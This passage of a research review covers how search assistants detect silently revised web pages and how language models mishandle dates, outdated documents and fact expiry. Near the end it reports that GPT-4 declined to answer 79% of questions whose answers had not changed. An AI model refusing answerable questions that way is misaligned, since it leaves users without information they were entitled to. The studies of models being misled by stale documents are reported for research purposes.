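Software documentation and legislation often have labelled versions, but ordinary search handles them badly. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) asked a standard retrieval system for the default value of a setting in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library. Version 2.0 didn't have the setting, but the system ranked the pages for versions 2.1 to 2.5 above the page for 2.0. Such systems rank passages by similarity to the question, and successive versions of a page are so alike that a version number hardly affects the ranking.

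VersionRAG stores each document's versions in order and searches only the version that the question is about. It also compares each version with the next and saves the differences as separate records. At best, it correctly answered 94.4% of 869 questions about software documentation.

Most of the gain came from choosing the right version. A plain filter on version labels scored 85.5%, about the same as the full system without its records of changes. But the records matter for changes that no version mentions. For example, one program's recent documentation pages all describe a feature that the older pages don't, but no page gives the release that added it. Finding that release requires comparing neighbouring versions. On such questions, the change records raised accuracy by 21 to 36 percentage points. A silent revision presents the same problem, since neither the old fare page nor the new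 one mentions the change.

VersionRAG had complete sets of labelled versions, while an assistant on the open web might have two or three snapshots. Dates are also an imperfect substitute for version labels. The documentation for Python 3.6.15 is newer than the documentation for 3.8.10, so sorting by date would put them in the wrong order.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different one. If the assistant's operator had stored a hash of the fare page in March, comparing it with a new hash in November would show whether the text had changed. The hashes wouldn't show what had changed, so it is worth storing the text as well. Change-tracking services make similar comparisons, but only for pages they have visited before.

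*ContextNest* (2026) describes a system that manages documents for AI agents and uses hashes to protect the version history itself. Each version's hash covers its content, author, time and place in the sequence, so altering the history later would create a mismatch. The system also logs which version an agent reads each time. An organisation could use it for its own documents, and an assistant that searched them could report exactly which text it had relied on, but the transit operator doesn't have to do anything similar.

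If no earlier copy of the page exists, a quotation elsewhere may preserve the old content. A local newspaper article from 5 March might give the single fare as 2.60 euros "according to the operator's website". Similarly, publishers' tweets preserved many of the headlines that Guo and colleagues saw change. A quotation is weaker evidence than a snapshot, because the reporter may have misread the page or meant another kind of ticket, and the newspaper may have revised its article since. Five websites that copied the same report count as one source.

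### Separating changed facts from changed layout

Two copies of a page almost never match exactly. Jones and Shankar (2016), in *Rules of Acquisition for Mementos and Their Content*, had to clean archived copies of nearly 700,000 web pages before they could compare them. Archives add their own banners and scripts, and the UK National Archives inserts "[ARCHIVED CONTENT]" at the start of the text. Archive.is puts the whole document on one line. Jones and Shankar deleted the scripts, style instructions and banners, extracted the text, and made the spacing uniform.

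They also had to make sure they had the right page. About 84,000 of the Internet Archive's copies merely forwarded the browser to another copy. WebCite, an archive for scholarly references, returned identical code for two different snapshots because the browser was supposed to load the real content afterwards. A program that compared only this code would detect no change.

The cleaned text still includes menus, advertisements and links to other articles. The simplest remedy is for the assistant to compare only the passage that supports its answer with the corresponding passage in the older copy, and check whether the claim is the same in both. The amount of changed text doesn't matter much, because a redesign can move every paragraph without changing the fare, and a one-digit edit can change it. The assistant should look closely at numbers, units, names, dates, conditions and words such as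 "not".

Some text varies by visitor or time of day. A site may show a different currency abroad, a discount to returning customers or an off-peak price in the evening. To check for this, the assistant can fetch the live page twice within a few minutes, if possible from two locations. Anything that differs between those copies could also differ from the snapshot even if nobody edited the page. The check can miss some of this variation, because an archive's crawler may have visited from another country or received the mobile version of the page.

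### The transit page, test by test

The invented page displays the date 3 March 2026, and its code has the same date. The server sends no `Last-Modified` header, and the sitemap gives every page on the site yesterday's date. None of this helps show whether the page has been revised. The assistant's fetch tool bypassed stored copies, so the retrieval date is 20 November.

The mention of an October decision in the main text shows only that somebody edited the page in October or November. If the decision was about night buses, the fare could have been 2.90 euros from the beginning.

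After removing the archive's banner from the 10 March snapshot, the assistant finds a fare of 2.60 euros for the same ticket, zone and class of passenger. A second fetch from another city also returns 2.90 euros, so the difference probably isn't due to the visitor's location. The operator changed the listed fare during the 255 days between the snapshot and the fetch.

The assistant then looks for a notice at the top and bottom of the page, next to the fare, and in any change log the page links to. It has to read the whole page, since a notice could be anywhere. If it finds none, the operator has silently revised the fare.

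Other evidence could narrow the 255 days, as the next table shows.

| Evidence | What it shows about the date of the change |
|---|---|
| A dated copy with the old fare | The fare changed after that copy |
| A dated copy with the new fare | The fare changed on or before the date of that copy |
| A later event in the sentence that gives the fare | Somebody wrote or edited that sentence after the event |
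| A later event elsewhere on the page | Somebody edited the page after the event, but not necessarily the fare |
| A reliable `Last-Modified` date | Nobody has changed the page since then |
| A version history | The exact time of the edit |

A snapshot from 12 September with the old fare would reduce the interval to 69 days. If a passenger had then posted a dated screenshot of the new fare on 4 October, that would reduce it to 22 days. The interval would contain at least one change, but there could have been more. For example, the fare could have gone from 2.60 to 2.75 on 15 September and to 2.90 on 1 October.

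If a tool might return a stored copy of a page, the date of the call can set the latest possible date for a change but not the earliest. If a call on 20 November returns the new fare, the operator must have changed it by then, however old the copy is. If the call returns the old fare, the assistant can't conclude that the operator still listed it on 20 November, because the copy might date from September.

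### Four verdicts

The check can end in one of four verdicts about a particular claim, not the whole page, since an editor can change one sentence without changing the rest.

| Verdict | Evidence it requires | On the transit page |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | A version history or a copy from close to the stated date has the same claim, and the passage mentions no later event | The snapshot of 10 March also gives 2.90 |
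| Revised with notice | The claim has changed since the stated date, and the page discloses a change | A note explains that the fare was 2.60 until October |
| Silently revised | The claim has changed since the stated date, and the page discloses nothing | The snapshot gives 2.60, the live page gives 2.90, and there is no note |
| Cannot tell | No usable earlier version exists, and nothing in the passage settles the question | There is no snapshot, and the October decision concerns night buses |

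An "Updated" label with no description of the change is the hardest case to classify. If the label is dated on or after the change, it is best to count it as a notice, though a poor one, because readers at least know that the text may be newer than the original publication date. If the label is dated before the change, it doesn't disclose that change, so the revision counts as silent.

Re-dated pages need an extra step. Suppose the page is headed "Updated 15 November 2026" and still gives the fare from the March snapshot. The claim hasn't changed since the stated date, so the verdict is "consistent". But the fare has been on the page since at least 10 March, so the assistant should treat the claim as that old despite the newer heading date.

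The verdict "consistent" also requires an archived copy from near the stated date. A snapshot from September that gives 2.90 would show only that the fare was the same in September, and the operator could have raised it in June. Without an earlier copy, the right verdict is "cannot tell", even if nothing on the page looks suspicious. Web archives have gaps, so this could be the verdict for a large share of obscure pages.

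These verdicts are a proposal, and their error rates are unknown. The two most likely mistakes are missing a revision, which leaves the reader no worse off than an ordinary citation would, and wrongly reporting a silent revision, which accuses a publisher of something it didn't do. It therefore makes sense to require more evidence for "silently revised" than for "cannot tell". The assistant should have either two dated texts that make different claims about the same thing or a passage that mentions an event later than its stated date, and in either case it should have searched the whole page for a notice.

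## What language models do with dates when sources conflict

After comparing a page with an archived copy, an assistant has two versions, each with its own dates, and must answer from the right one. Many language models did this badly in experiments from 2025 and 2026. An irrelevant date could make a model favour the old version, and dates that should have cast doubt on an old document often had little effect. The newest models did much better in the one experiment that included them.

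### Swapping two retrieval dates

Oh and colleagues tested whether a retrieval date can change an answer by itself. They took 595 English Wikipedia pages on which the answer to a question had changed, and gave the model excerpts from an older and a newer version of each page, along with each version's revision timestamp and a retrieval date. Each question was about what was true on a particular day. The newer version already existed by then, so it was the right one to use, although the researchers didn't require the excerpts to include the answer. For example, the model had to name the team that Jordan Harris, an ice hockey player who went from Columbus to Boston, played for on 16 July 2025.

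The researchers gave one version the retrieval date 16 July and the other 17 July, then swapped the two dates and changed nothing else. The instructions explained retrieval and revision dates and pointed out that a tool can fetch a version after its revision. The revision timestamps still showed which version was newer, so the model had no good reason to change its answer.

Five open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters gave the correct answer 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points less often when the date in the question was on the older version of a page rather than the newer one. Accuracy fell from 77.1% to 28.3% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and from 51.0% to 3.7% for Microsoft's Phi-4. The models mostly gave the old answer instead, and its share rose by 37.6 to 49.8 points. On 128 pages outside the first set, accuracy fell by 38.3 to 53.1 points.

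Oh and colleagues also tested several simple explanations. If one of them accounted for the whole effect, the loss in the matching test should have disappeared.

| Possible explanation | Test | Loss of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The models choose the version with the earlier retrieval date | Use the question's date and the day before, so that the matching date is the later one | 29.0–39.6 |
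| The models think they should use retrieval dates | Tell them not to choose between versions by retrieval date | 37.9–50.8 |
| The models take both versions for copies of the live page | Tell them that both are archived versions | 42.2–57.8 |
| The models remember the old answer from training | Use short records about invented organisations | 92.2–95.7 |
| The models look for an identical string of characters | Write the month in the question as a word | 31.6–53.1 |

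The models' scores fell so much on invented records partly because they started higher, at 96.9% to 100% without retrieval dates. The invented records also lacked clues that real pages contain, such as a list of a player's former teams. Oh and colleagues did not test whether such clues explain the difference.

The effect of retrieval dates depends on how close they are to the question's date. When the two retrieval dates were one day and seven days after the question's date, four of the five models still lost 28.2 to 38.9 points of accuracy if the older version had the closer date. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, hardly changed. When both retrieval dates were months after the question's date, swapping them changed accuracy by at most 6.2 points, and none of these changes was statistically reliable.

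These models most likely treat a date at or near the one in the question as a sign of the right document, without properly accounting for what the date describes. In a related comparison, answers also changed in response to publication dates, "last modified" dates, and dates that the instructions described as administrative and unrelated to the page's freshness.

An archive check could mislead the assistant in the same way. Suppose that on 20 November the assistant requests the transit page's 10 March snapshot, and its fetch tool labels the snapshot with the request date. The search company copied the live page on 19 November. The old fare of 2.60 euros is then dated 20 November, the day the user is asking about, while the current fare of 2.90 euros is dated 19 November. A developer can avoid this by labelling the snapshot with its capture date.

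### Reasoning and the newest models

The five models answered without first writing out any reasoning. Oh and colleagues repeated the swap on the same 128 pages with models that do reason, including two of the strongest publicly available models in October 2026.

| Model | Reasoning | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Off | −30.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | On | −11.1 |
| Ministral-3-14B | On | −13.1 |
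| Nemotron-3-Nano | On | −51.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Low effort | −0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | High effort | −1.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Low effort | −2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | High effort | −0.4 |

The two Qwen3.5 rows give the cleanest evidence about reasoning because they differ only in that setting. Reasoning removed almost two thirds of the loss. However, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano used reasoning and still lost as much as the worst models without it.

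For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the changes were too small to distinguish from zero. Memory alone doesn't explain this, because without the documents the models answered only 21.9% and 7.8% of the questions correctly, respectively, at high effort. On the pages for the questions they missed, the swap lowered their scores by no more than 2.5 points.

Both models also got every invented record right at high effort, whichever version had the matching date. At low effort, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14.1 points, mostly because of how it phrased its answers. Of its 256 answers in the worse arrangement, 255 contained the correct answer, though 21 of those also mentioned the old one. The scoring accepted only exact matches, so it counted longer or hedged answers as wrong.

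Users can't turn reasoning off completely in either model, so the experiment can't show whether the models resist the swap because of reasoning or because of other differences from the older models.

### The cost of showing a retrieval date

An assistant can't report a retrieval date unless its software records one, and the obvious way to provide it is to put it in the model's input. Oh and colleagues found that this can make answers worse even when the date is genuine. They collected both versions of each of the 128 pages on 11 October 2026, six months to two years after the dates in the questions. The five open models scored 3.5 to 15.2 points lower when the input included that date next to both versions than when it included no retrieval dates, and the drop was statistically reliable for three of them.

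The extra fields and their explanation may have distracted the models, so the date itself may not be the main cause of the drop. Scores fell by 1.2 to 8.6 points even when the date was replaced with "unknown", and the further drop with the real date was too small to be reliable.

An assistant answering a question about today will often fetch all its sources today, so they will all have the same date as the question. Oh and colleagues approximated this on 596 pages by giving both versions of each page the date in the question. Accuracy was 0.8 to 4.9 points lower for four models than when the dates were given as "unknown", and 12.9 points lower for Phi-4, though some of Phi-4's inexact answers still contained the right one. These drops are much smaller than those from the swap, and probably closer to what happens in ordinary use.

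These results come from the five open models without reasoning, so they may not apply to the newest assistants. As a precaution, the assistant's software could keep the retrieval date out of the text the model reads and add it to the citation afterwards, although none of these studies tested that.

Software can also choose the version before the model sees either. For questions about the earlier of two dates, Oh and colleagues supplied only the latest version that existed on that date. Accuracy was 15.0 to 30.9 points higher than when the models received both versions without retrieval dates, so the models had trouble choosing even without a misleading retrieval date. But this method needs a reliable revision date, which Wikipedia provides and most web pages don't. It can also discard a later version that corrects a mistake in the earlier one.

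### One outdated document against a correct memory

In these tests the model always received text from the right version. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) studied the case where the only document is out of date and the correct answer exists only in the model's memory. They collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies, each with dated official sources. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, a 1984 ruling that had required courts to defer to federal agencies' reading of unclear laws.

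The term "stale-document poisoning" describes a model that answers correctly on its own and then gets the question wrong after reading an outdated document. The poisoning rate is

*P* = (questions right without the document and wrong with it) / (questions right without the document).

It leaves out questions that the model would have got wrong anyway.

The document was a single line giving a year and the old recommendation. With no instruction to trust it, the line overturned 30% of the correct medical answers from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 37% of those from Qwen2.5-7B. When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Without that instruction, labeling the document "most current" raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61% but had no reliable effect on Llama's. The Qwen result suggests that an unearned "updated" label on a web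 page could similarly influence some models.

Across four open models and all four subjects, poisoning rates with the instruction ranged from 17% for Llama-3.1-70B on software to 91% for the same model on medicine. Larger models were not consistently more resistant, and knowing the subject well did not consistently help either. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It abandoned far fewer in other subjects, including 12 of 46 in law, though those samples were small.

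The rates with the instruction partly measure obedience to the user, so the 30% and 37% rates are better evidence about the models' own judgement. Following documents is also often the right thing to do. When Ahmed and colleagues replaced the outdated medical document with a current one, the models answered at least 86 of the 87 questions correctly, including nearly all those they had missed without help. An assistant that ignored its sources would lose this benefit, but the models lacked a way to tell outdated documents from current ones.

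The GPT-5.5 result is consistent with the good performance of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on swapped dates, because the tasks differed. Those two models only had to choose between two versions, with timestamps showing which was newer. GPT-5.5 had to rely on its memory over the only document it had. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have not been tested on an outdated document on its own.

Models also remember recent changes least reliably, and such changes are a common reason to search. Nearly all of the 12 models in the study scored 94% or more on medical reversals that predated their training by years. On recent reversals, GPT-4o scored 76% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87%. A model that never learned of a change will probably repeat an outdated document because it doesn't know the correct answer.

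Recognising an old document doesn't ensure a correct answer either. In a separate test, Ahmed and colleagues asked two small models to label each medical recommendation as current, superseded or uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated recommendations as superseded, but it also mislabelled 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5-7B labelled 76 of the outdated ones as uncertain. When the same outdated recommendations appeared in a prompt with the instruction to follow them, Llama still got 35 of 53 questions wrong, and Qwen got 36 of 49 wrong. An assistant could therefore warn its reader that a source looks outdated and still repeat the source's claim as the answer.

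### Publication dates and expiry dates

A document's date shows how old it is, but not when its advice stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues tested this difference on 50 reversals for which official sources gave a clear end date. They showed the model the same old document twice, once with an answer date when the advice was still valid and once with a date after it had lapsed. A good model should choose the old answer for the first date and the new answer for the second.

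The researchers scored this as the share of old answers before the advice lapsed minus the share after. A score of 1 means the model always switched, and 0 means the date made no difference overall. In two further versions of the test, the researchers also included the advice's end date in the prompt, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
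|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, the two large models made the required switch on only 6 and 7 of the 50 reversals. With an explicit end date, Qwen2.5-72B made all 50 switches in both formats, and Llama-3.1-70B made 47 with the sentence and 50 with the table.

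Some of the low scores in the first column reflect a failure to recall that a source was withdrawn, rather than a failure to use dates. Suppose a guideline was published in 2019 and withdrawn in 2024, and a model is asked to answer first as of 2023 and then as of 2025. Those dates don't reveal the withdrawal, so the model has to recall that it happened and roughly when. If the prompt states the withdrawal date, the model only has to compare two dates. The small models' low scores in the other columns are clearer evidence of a failure to use dates, because those prompts contained all the necessary information.

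Ahmed and colleagues also examined the internal workings of the two large models, using up to 20 reversals on which each model had behaved correctly. They copied the internal representation of the answer date from the prompt where the advice was valid into the prompt where it had lapsed. This moved the model's preference almost entirely back to the old answer, while doing the same with the document's own date had almost no effect. In these cases, then, the model was using the answer date to make its choice.

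An assistant could learn how long a fare will apply from a line such as "valid until 31 December 2026" on a fare page. Most pages probably have no such line, so the assistant usually has to estimate how long a claim will stay true.

### Preferring the newest date

A model can also give dates too much weight. In the earliest of these experiments, *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, on re-ranking, which means reordering search results by relevance. Each model ranked 100 passages for each of 129 search queries. The researchers then put an invented publication date on every passage and asked the model to rank them again. The dates rose by one year per passage, from 1 January 1926 for the passage in first place to 2025 for the one in last place.

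After the second ranking, the average date in the top ten was 0.8 to 4.8 years newer, depending on the model and the set of queries. One passage moved 95 places. Larger models generally changed the rankings less. A model that sorted purely by date would have made the top ten 90 years newer, so relevance still mattered far more than dates. Some of the shift would have occurred without any preference for new dates, because the top ten started with the ten oldest dates and any passage that entered it made it newer.

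In a second test, Fang and colleagues gave four open models pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They then added a 1980 date to the passage the model had preferred and a 2025 date to the other. This reversed up to 25% of the preferences on average. When two passages are equally relevant, their dates may therefore decide which one an assistant reads.

Search systems sometimes favour new dates deliberately. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that scores a document *d* for a question *q* as

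*s*(*d*, *q*) = 0.5 × similarity(*d*, *q*) + 0.5 × recency(*d*) + 0.1 × notice(*d*).

For each question, the collection contained one current document and two outdated ones. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the collection to 1 for the newest, and notice is 1 if the document explicitly mentions one recommendation replacing another.

With correct dates, the re-ranker reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in tests with Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o on law and medicine. Three of the four reductions were statistically reliable. Poisoning remained common. GPT-4o's rate in law, for example, fell only from 70% to 61%. With no dates, the re-ranker made little difference. With incorrect dates, it never ranked the current document first in any subject, so it did worse than a search that ignored dates.

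The formula explains this failure because reversing the dates can give the oldest document in the collection 0.5 points for recency and the newest none. An accurate notice adds only 0.1 points, so a current document that has one would still need a similarity score more than 0.8 higher to outrank the oldest. When a publisher re-dates a single page, the effect on that page is the same, because an old claim gets the recency score of a new one.

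Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, built a test in which choosing the newest document isn't enough. They noticed that in two earlier benchmarks almost every misleading document was older than the correct one, which rewards a model for simply picking the latest date. Their own test has 144 questions about facts that change quickly. For each one, they mixed the correct pages with up to 20 misleading ones of several kinds:

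- real pages that had gone out of date
- real pages, often newer than the correct ones, that answered a slightly different question
- outdated pages with a newer date and the same claims
- pages that a language model had rewritten to contain a false answer

The table shows how often three models answered correctly with each mixture.

| Pages added to the correct ones | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
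|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| Outdated pages and answers to different questions | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| The same, plus re-dated and false pages | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

Outdated pages with correct dates lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points. Adding re-dated and false pages lowered it by a further 12 to 19 points, but these always appeared together, so the results don't show how much of that loss came from re-dating. The re-dated pages also had invented addresses such as "totally-real-news.info", which made them easier to dismiss than real pages re-dated by their publishers, since those keep their trustworthy addresses.

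In another test, Hu and colleagues isolated the effect of dates by swapping those of the outdated and correct pages without changing the text. This lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. Swapping web addresses between correct and misleading pages in the harder mixture lowered it by 23.6 points. By this measure, the models relied more on where a page came from than on when it was published.

The prompt in these tests included an instruction to order the documents by date and find the most recent value that still held. A model that followed this instruction with the wrong dates would make mistakes, so a loss of only 7.3 points suggests that the models also used the content. Oh and colleagues found much larger losses, of 37.6 to 51.4 points. The models in Hu and colleagues' test reasoned before answering and had much longer texts, with more clues about the order of events. Either difference could explain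 the gap, but nobody has tested them separately.

Asking the model to judge the documents before answering helped more than ranking them partly by date. In the mixture that included re-dated and false pages, with addresses visible, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy rose from 43.1% to 57.6% when it first filtered out irrelevant, outdated or untrustworthy pages. A re-ranker that combined similarity with recency lowered it to 40.3%. Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern, with 59.0% after filtering and 36.8% after re-ranking. When prompted to judge the pages, these models did so better than their direct answers suggested they could.

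### Newer facts that models hold but do not use

A model's training data contains old and new versions of many facts, so conflicts can arise even when the model is given no document. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) examined 8,746 changes of office holder, in positions such as head of government, chief executive and sports coach. They asked four small open models who held each position, once without a date and once with a date in the new holder's term, and compared the probabilities each model gave to the old and new names.

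On 4.1% to 10.3% of the records for which the model could produce the new name with enough confidence, it favoured the old name when the question had no date and the new name when it had one. In these cases the model had learned the newer fact but didn't use it by default. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, found internal routes by which a year in the prompt selects among such competing facts.

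Putting a short date before the question made the model favour the new name in 61% to 81% of the conflicts. An instruction to give the most up-to-date fact did so in only 15% to 42%. The first result is partly built into the design, because Hossain and colleagues had selected these cases by how the model responded to a differently worded date. The comparison still suggests that a specific date helps these models much more than a general request for current information, though a date can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

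The researchers also tried to detect the conflicts from the model's internal state. Their detector scored between 0.47 and 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the internal state of a small model of this kind is a poor indicator that its default answer is out of date. All four models were base models, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When they wrote freely instead of choosing between two names, they often produced no name.

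A search assistant risks treating an old page as confirmation of an answer that comes from outdated training data. If the model's default answer is a company's former chief executive and the page it finds names the same person, both may date from before the change.

### From experiments to deployed search

All five studies found cases in which a date, or the lack of one, changed a model's answer even though the facts gave no reason for the change. The effect ranged from almost nothing to more than 90 points, depending on the model and the test. None of these figures measures how often real assistants give wrong answers because of dates.

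For a swap like the one Oh and colleagues tested, that rate would depend on three things:

error rate = (share of questions with conflicting versions in the input) × (share of those in which the dates favour the wrong version) × (additional chance of a wrong answer in that case).

The experiment measured only the third term, the loss of accuracy, because the researchers supplied both versions and chose the dates. As an invented example, if 5% of questions brought up conflicting versions, the dates favoured the wrong version in 10% of those cases, and accuracy then fell by 40 points, misleading dates would make a further 0.2% of answers wrong. With the losses that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed, the figure would be close to zero. Oh and colleagues say that the losses they measured don't estimate error rates in live systems.

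The other experiments have similar limits. Ahmed and colleagues inserted the outdated document themselves, but a real search would often return a current one too. Fang and colleagues spread their invented dates over a century. Hossain and colleagues chose facts that had changed and warn that their rates don't show how common the problem is among real questions.

In a second part of their study, the one closest to real use, Hu and colleagues put the same 144 questions to models with live web search. GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.6%. To find the cause of the errors, the researchers gave the model only the correct pages and asked again. If it now answered correctly, they added the other search results. If it then failed, the other results had misled it even though it had the information it needed.

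Among the errors they reviewed, 88.9% of GPT-5.4's and all of Gemini's involved a failure after the search, either this kind or a failure to understand the correct pages. Only 27.8% of GPT-5.4's errors and 23.1% of Gemini's involved a failure to find the right pages, and some errors involved failures both during and after the search. Better search alone would not have fixed most of these answers.

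But the questions came from sets designed to be difficult, including one whose creators had revised each question until leading models failed, so ordinary users would probably see fewer errors. Gemini also used OpenAI's search tool in this test instead of its own. The category of misleading pages includes pages that answered the wrong question or came from a poor source, as well as pages with old facts or wrong dates. Measuring how often models make date errors would require a sample of ordinary user questions, a record of the dates the model received with each page, and a check of every answer against what was true when the model answered.

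## Estimating whether a dated claim is still true

A search assistant that knows when a claim was written or last checked still has to judge whether the claim holds on the question date. The answer depends on how much time has passed and how quickly that kind of fact changes. After eight months, a bus fare is probably still right, but a share price is almost certainly wrong.

### Recency calibration

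An assistant has good recency calibration if its confidence that claims are still true matches how often they are. Suppose it gives each of 100 fares from old pages an 80% chance of being current. If about 80 are current, the assistant is well calibrated. If only 50 are, it is overconfident. If 98 are, it is too cautious, and its readers will waste time rechecking.

The usual measure of this mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. Zhang and Choi calculate it by sorting answers by confidence, dividing them into ten groups of equal size, and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct:

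ECE = (1/10) × Σ |average confidence in the group − share correct in the group|.

A perfect score is 0. A group with an average confidence of 0.9 and only 60% correct answers adds 0.03.

If 70% of the claims in a test are still true, an assistant can get an ECE near zero by giving every claim a 70% chance, but those scores don't help anyone tell a current fare from an old one. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The Brier score, another common measure, is sensitive to both poor calibration and poor separation.

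Research on calibration often leaves out claims whose truth changes over time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), for example, does not cover them. The closest evidence comes from research on how long facts stay true.

### Predicting how long a fact will last

Zhang and Choi introduced fact duration prediction, the task of estimating how long a statement will remain true. They wanted to help models trained on 2018 data answer questions asked in 2021. Of the 322 questions in their main test, 157 had a new answer by 2021. One model, Google's T5, answered from memory and scored 36.0% against the 2018 answers but 17.4% against the 2021 answers. Its confidence didn't fall as much as its accuracy, so its expected calibration error, which measures the gap between the two, doubled from 0.13 to 0.26.

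Zhang and Choi trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict durations by filling in a blank after each statement ("lasting ..."). The training examples came from a database of dated facts and from news sentences that mention a length of time, such as one about a footballer signing a 12-month contract. Their models predicted 65% of durations to within three years, compared with 11% for a baseline that always guessed the average.

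The basic rule is to lower confidence once the elapsed time exceeds the expected duration. In one version, the system predicted a single duration and set the confidence to zero when the gap reached it. In the main version, it gave a probability to each of 13 possible durations. It then multiplied the original confidence *c* by the probability that the duration *d* was at least as long as the gap *m*:

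*c*ₘ = *c* × P(*d* ≥ *m*).

For example, if a fact has a 30% chance of lasting one year and a 70% chance of lasting five, a confidence of 0.8 becomes 0.56 after three years.

The table shows the ECE for T5 and for DPR, a system that looked up its answers in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

| Adjustment to confidence | T5 | DPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.433 |
| Equal reduction for every answer | 0.180 | 0.259 |
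| One predicted duration per fact | 0.185 | 0.268 |
| Probabilities for 13 durations | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Perfect knowledge of which answers had changed | 0.116 | 0.172 |

Zhang and Choi describe the improvement as a 50% to 60% reduction in ECE. The main version reduced it by 51% for T5 and 46% for DPR, and a variant that used the average predicted duration reached 59% for DPR.

Much of this improvement came from lowering confidence in general. Reducing every answer's confidence by the same amount achieved 63% of the main version's improvement for T5 and 88% for DPR. The duration predictions corrected overconfidence well but did little to help the systems tell right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC moving from 0.766 to 0.765 for T5 and from 0.629 to 0.654 for DPR. The test covered only one three-year gap, and it counted answers that had been wrong from the start along with those that had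 gone out of date.

Some errors came from ignoring start dates, the simplification described in the first section. For example, a model with 2018 data gave 2010 as the year a volcano last erupted in Iceland. The duration system predicted that such an answer would stay true for ten years, so it treated the answer as likely still correct, but another volcano erupted there in March 2021.

Warning readers that a claim may be outdated, without estimating how long it will stay true, can lead to too much caution. When Zhang and Choi gave the same questions to GPT-4, it declined to answer 95% of the ones whose answers had changed, often mentioning the date its training data ended. It also declined to answer 79% of the ones whose answers hadn't changed.

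### How often answers change

Later researchers tested whether language models can recognise changeable facts. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) found that six models' confidence differed consistently between facts that can change and facts that can't. The differences may be too small to rely on. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) found correlations of only 0.17 to 0.35 between a model's uncertainty about its answer and whether the answer could change.

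In a study by Pletenev and colleagues, trained linguists labeled questions, mostly from users of an AI chat assistant, by whether their answers were permanent or changeable. A small classifier trained on these labels scored 0.906 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.807 when asked directly, and random guessing scored 0.637. The classifier had trouble with superlatives. For instance, it treated the name of the world's most popular social network as permanent.

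A search assistant needs more than two categories, because an answer that changes every hour needs different treatment from one that changes every ten years. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) presents RecencyQA, a dataset of 4,031 questions sorted into twelve categories by how soon the answer is likely to change, from "an hour" through "a few weeks" and "a few years" to "never".

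Piryani and colleagues also divide the dataset's questions into 2,910 stationary ones, whose answers change at a steady rate, and 1,121 non-stationary ones, whose rate of change depends on circumstances. For example, the date of an annual conference changes once a year, while the leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games and then stays the same until the next Games.

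#### Labels made by a model

Language models produced the labels in three steps:

1. Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, chose one of the twelve classes for each question. It did this 13 times, and the most common choice became the main label.
2. Three other models voted on whether the question was stationary. If Llama had chosen more than one class, the question counted as non-stationary whatever the vote. If Llama had always chosen the same class but the vote was non-stationary, the researchers discarded the question.
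3. Llama wrote a short description of circumstances to go with each label, such as a period of economic instability for a question about inflation. It then classified the question again with that description, to check that it chose the intended class.

The labels are therefore a model's estimates of how often answers change, and nobody compared them with dated records of the answers. The second step also treats Llama's inconsistency as a property of the question, so a question whose answer changes at a steady rate could be labeled non-stationary if that rate is unfamiliar to Llama. Choosing 13 times among 12 classes guarantees only that at least one class appears twice, not the strict majority that Piryani and colleagues claim.

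Graduate students checked 240 questions, with three people labelling each one. Their majority choice matched the dataset's class 76% of the time and was within one class of it 81% of the time, so most disagreements were larger than one class. They agreed with the dataset on whether a question was stationary 78% of the time. The students had read Llama's descriptions of the circumstances, which were written to suggest a particular class, and they too estimated rates of change without looking them up.

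#### How well models classify

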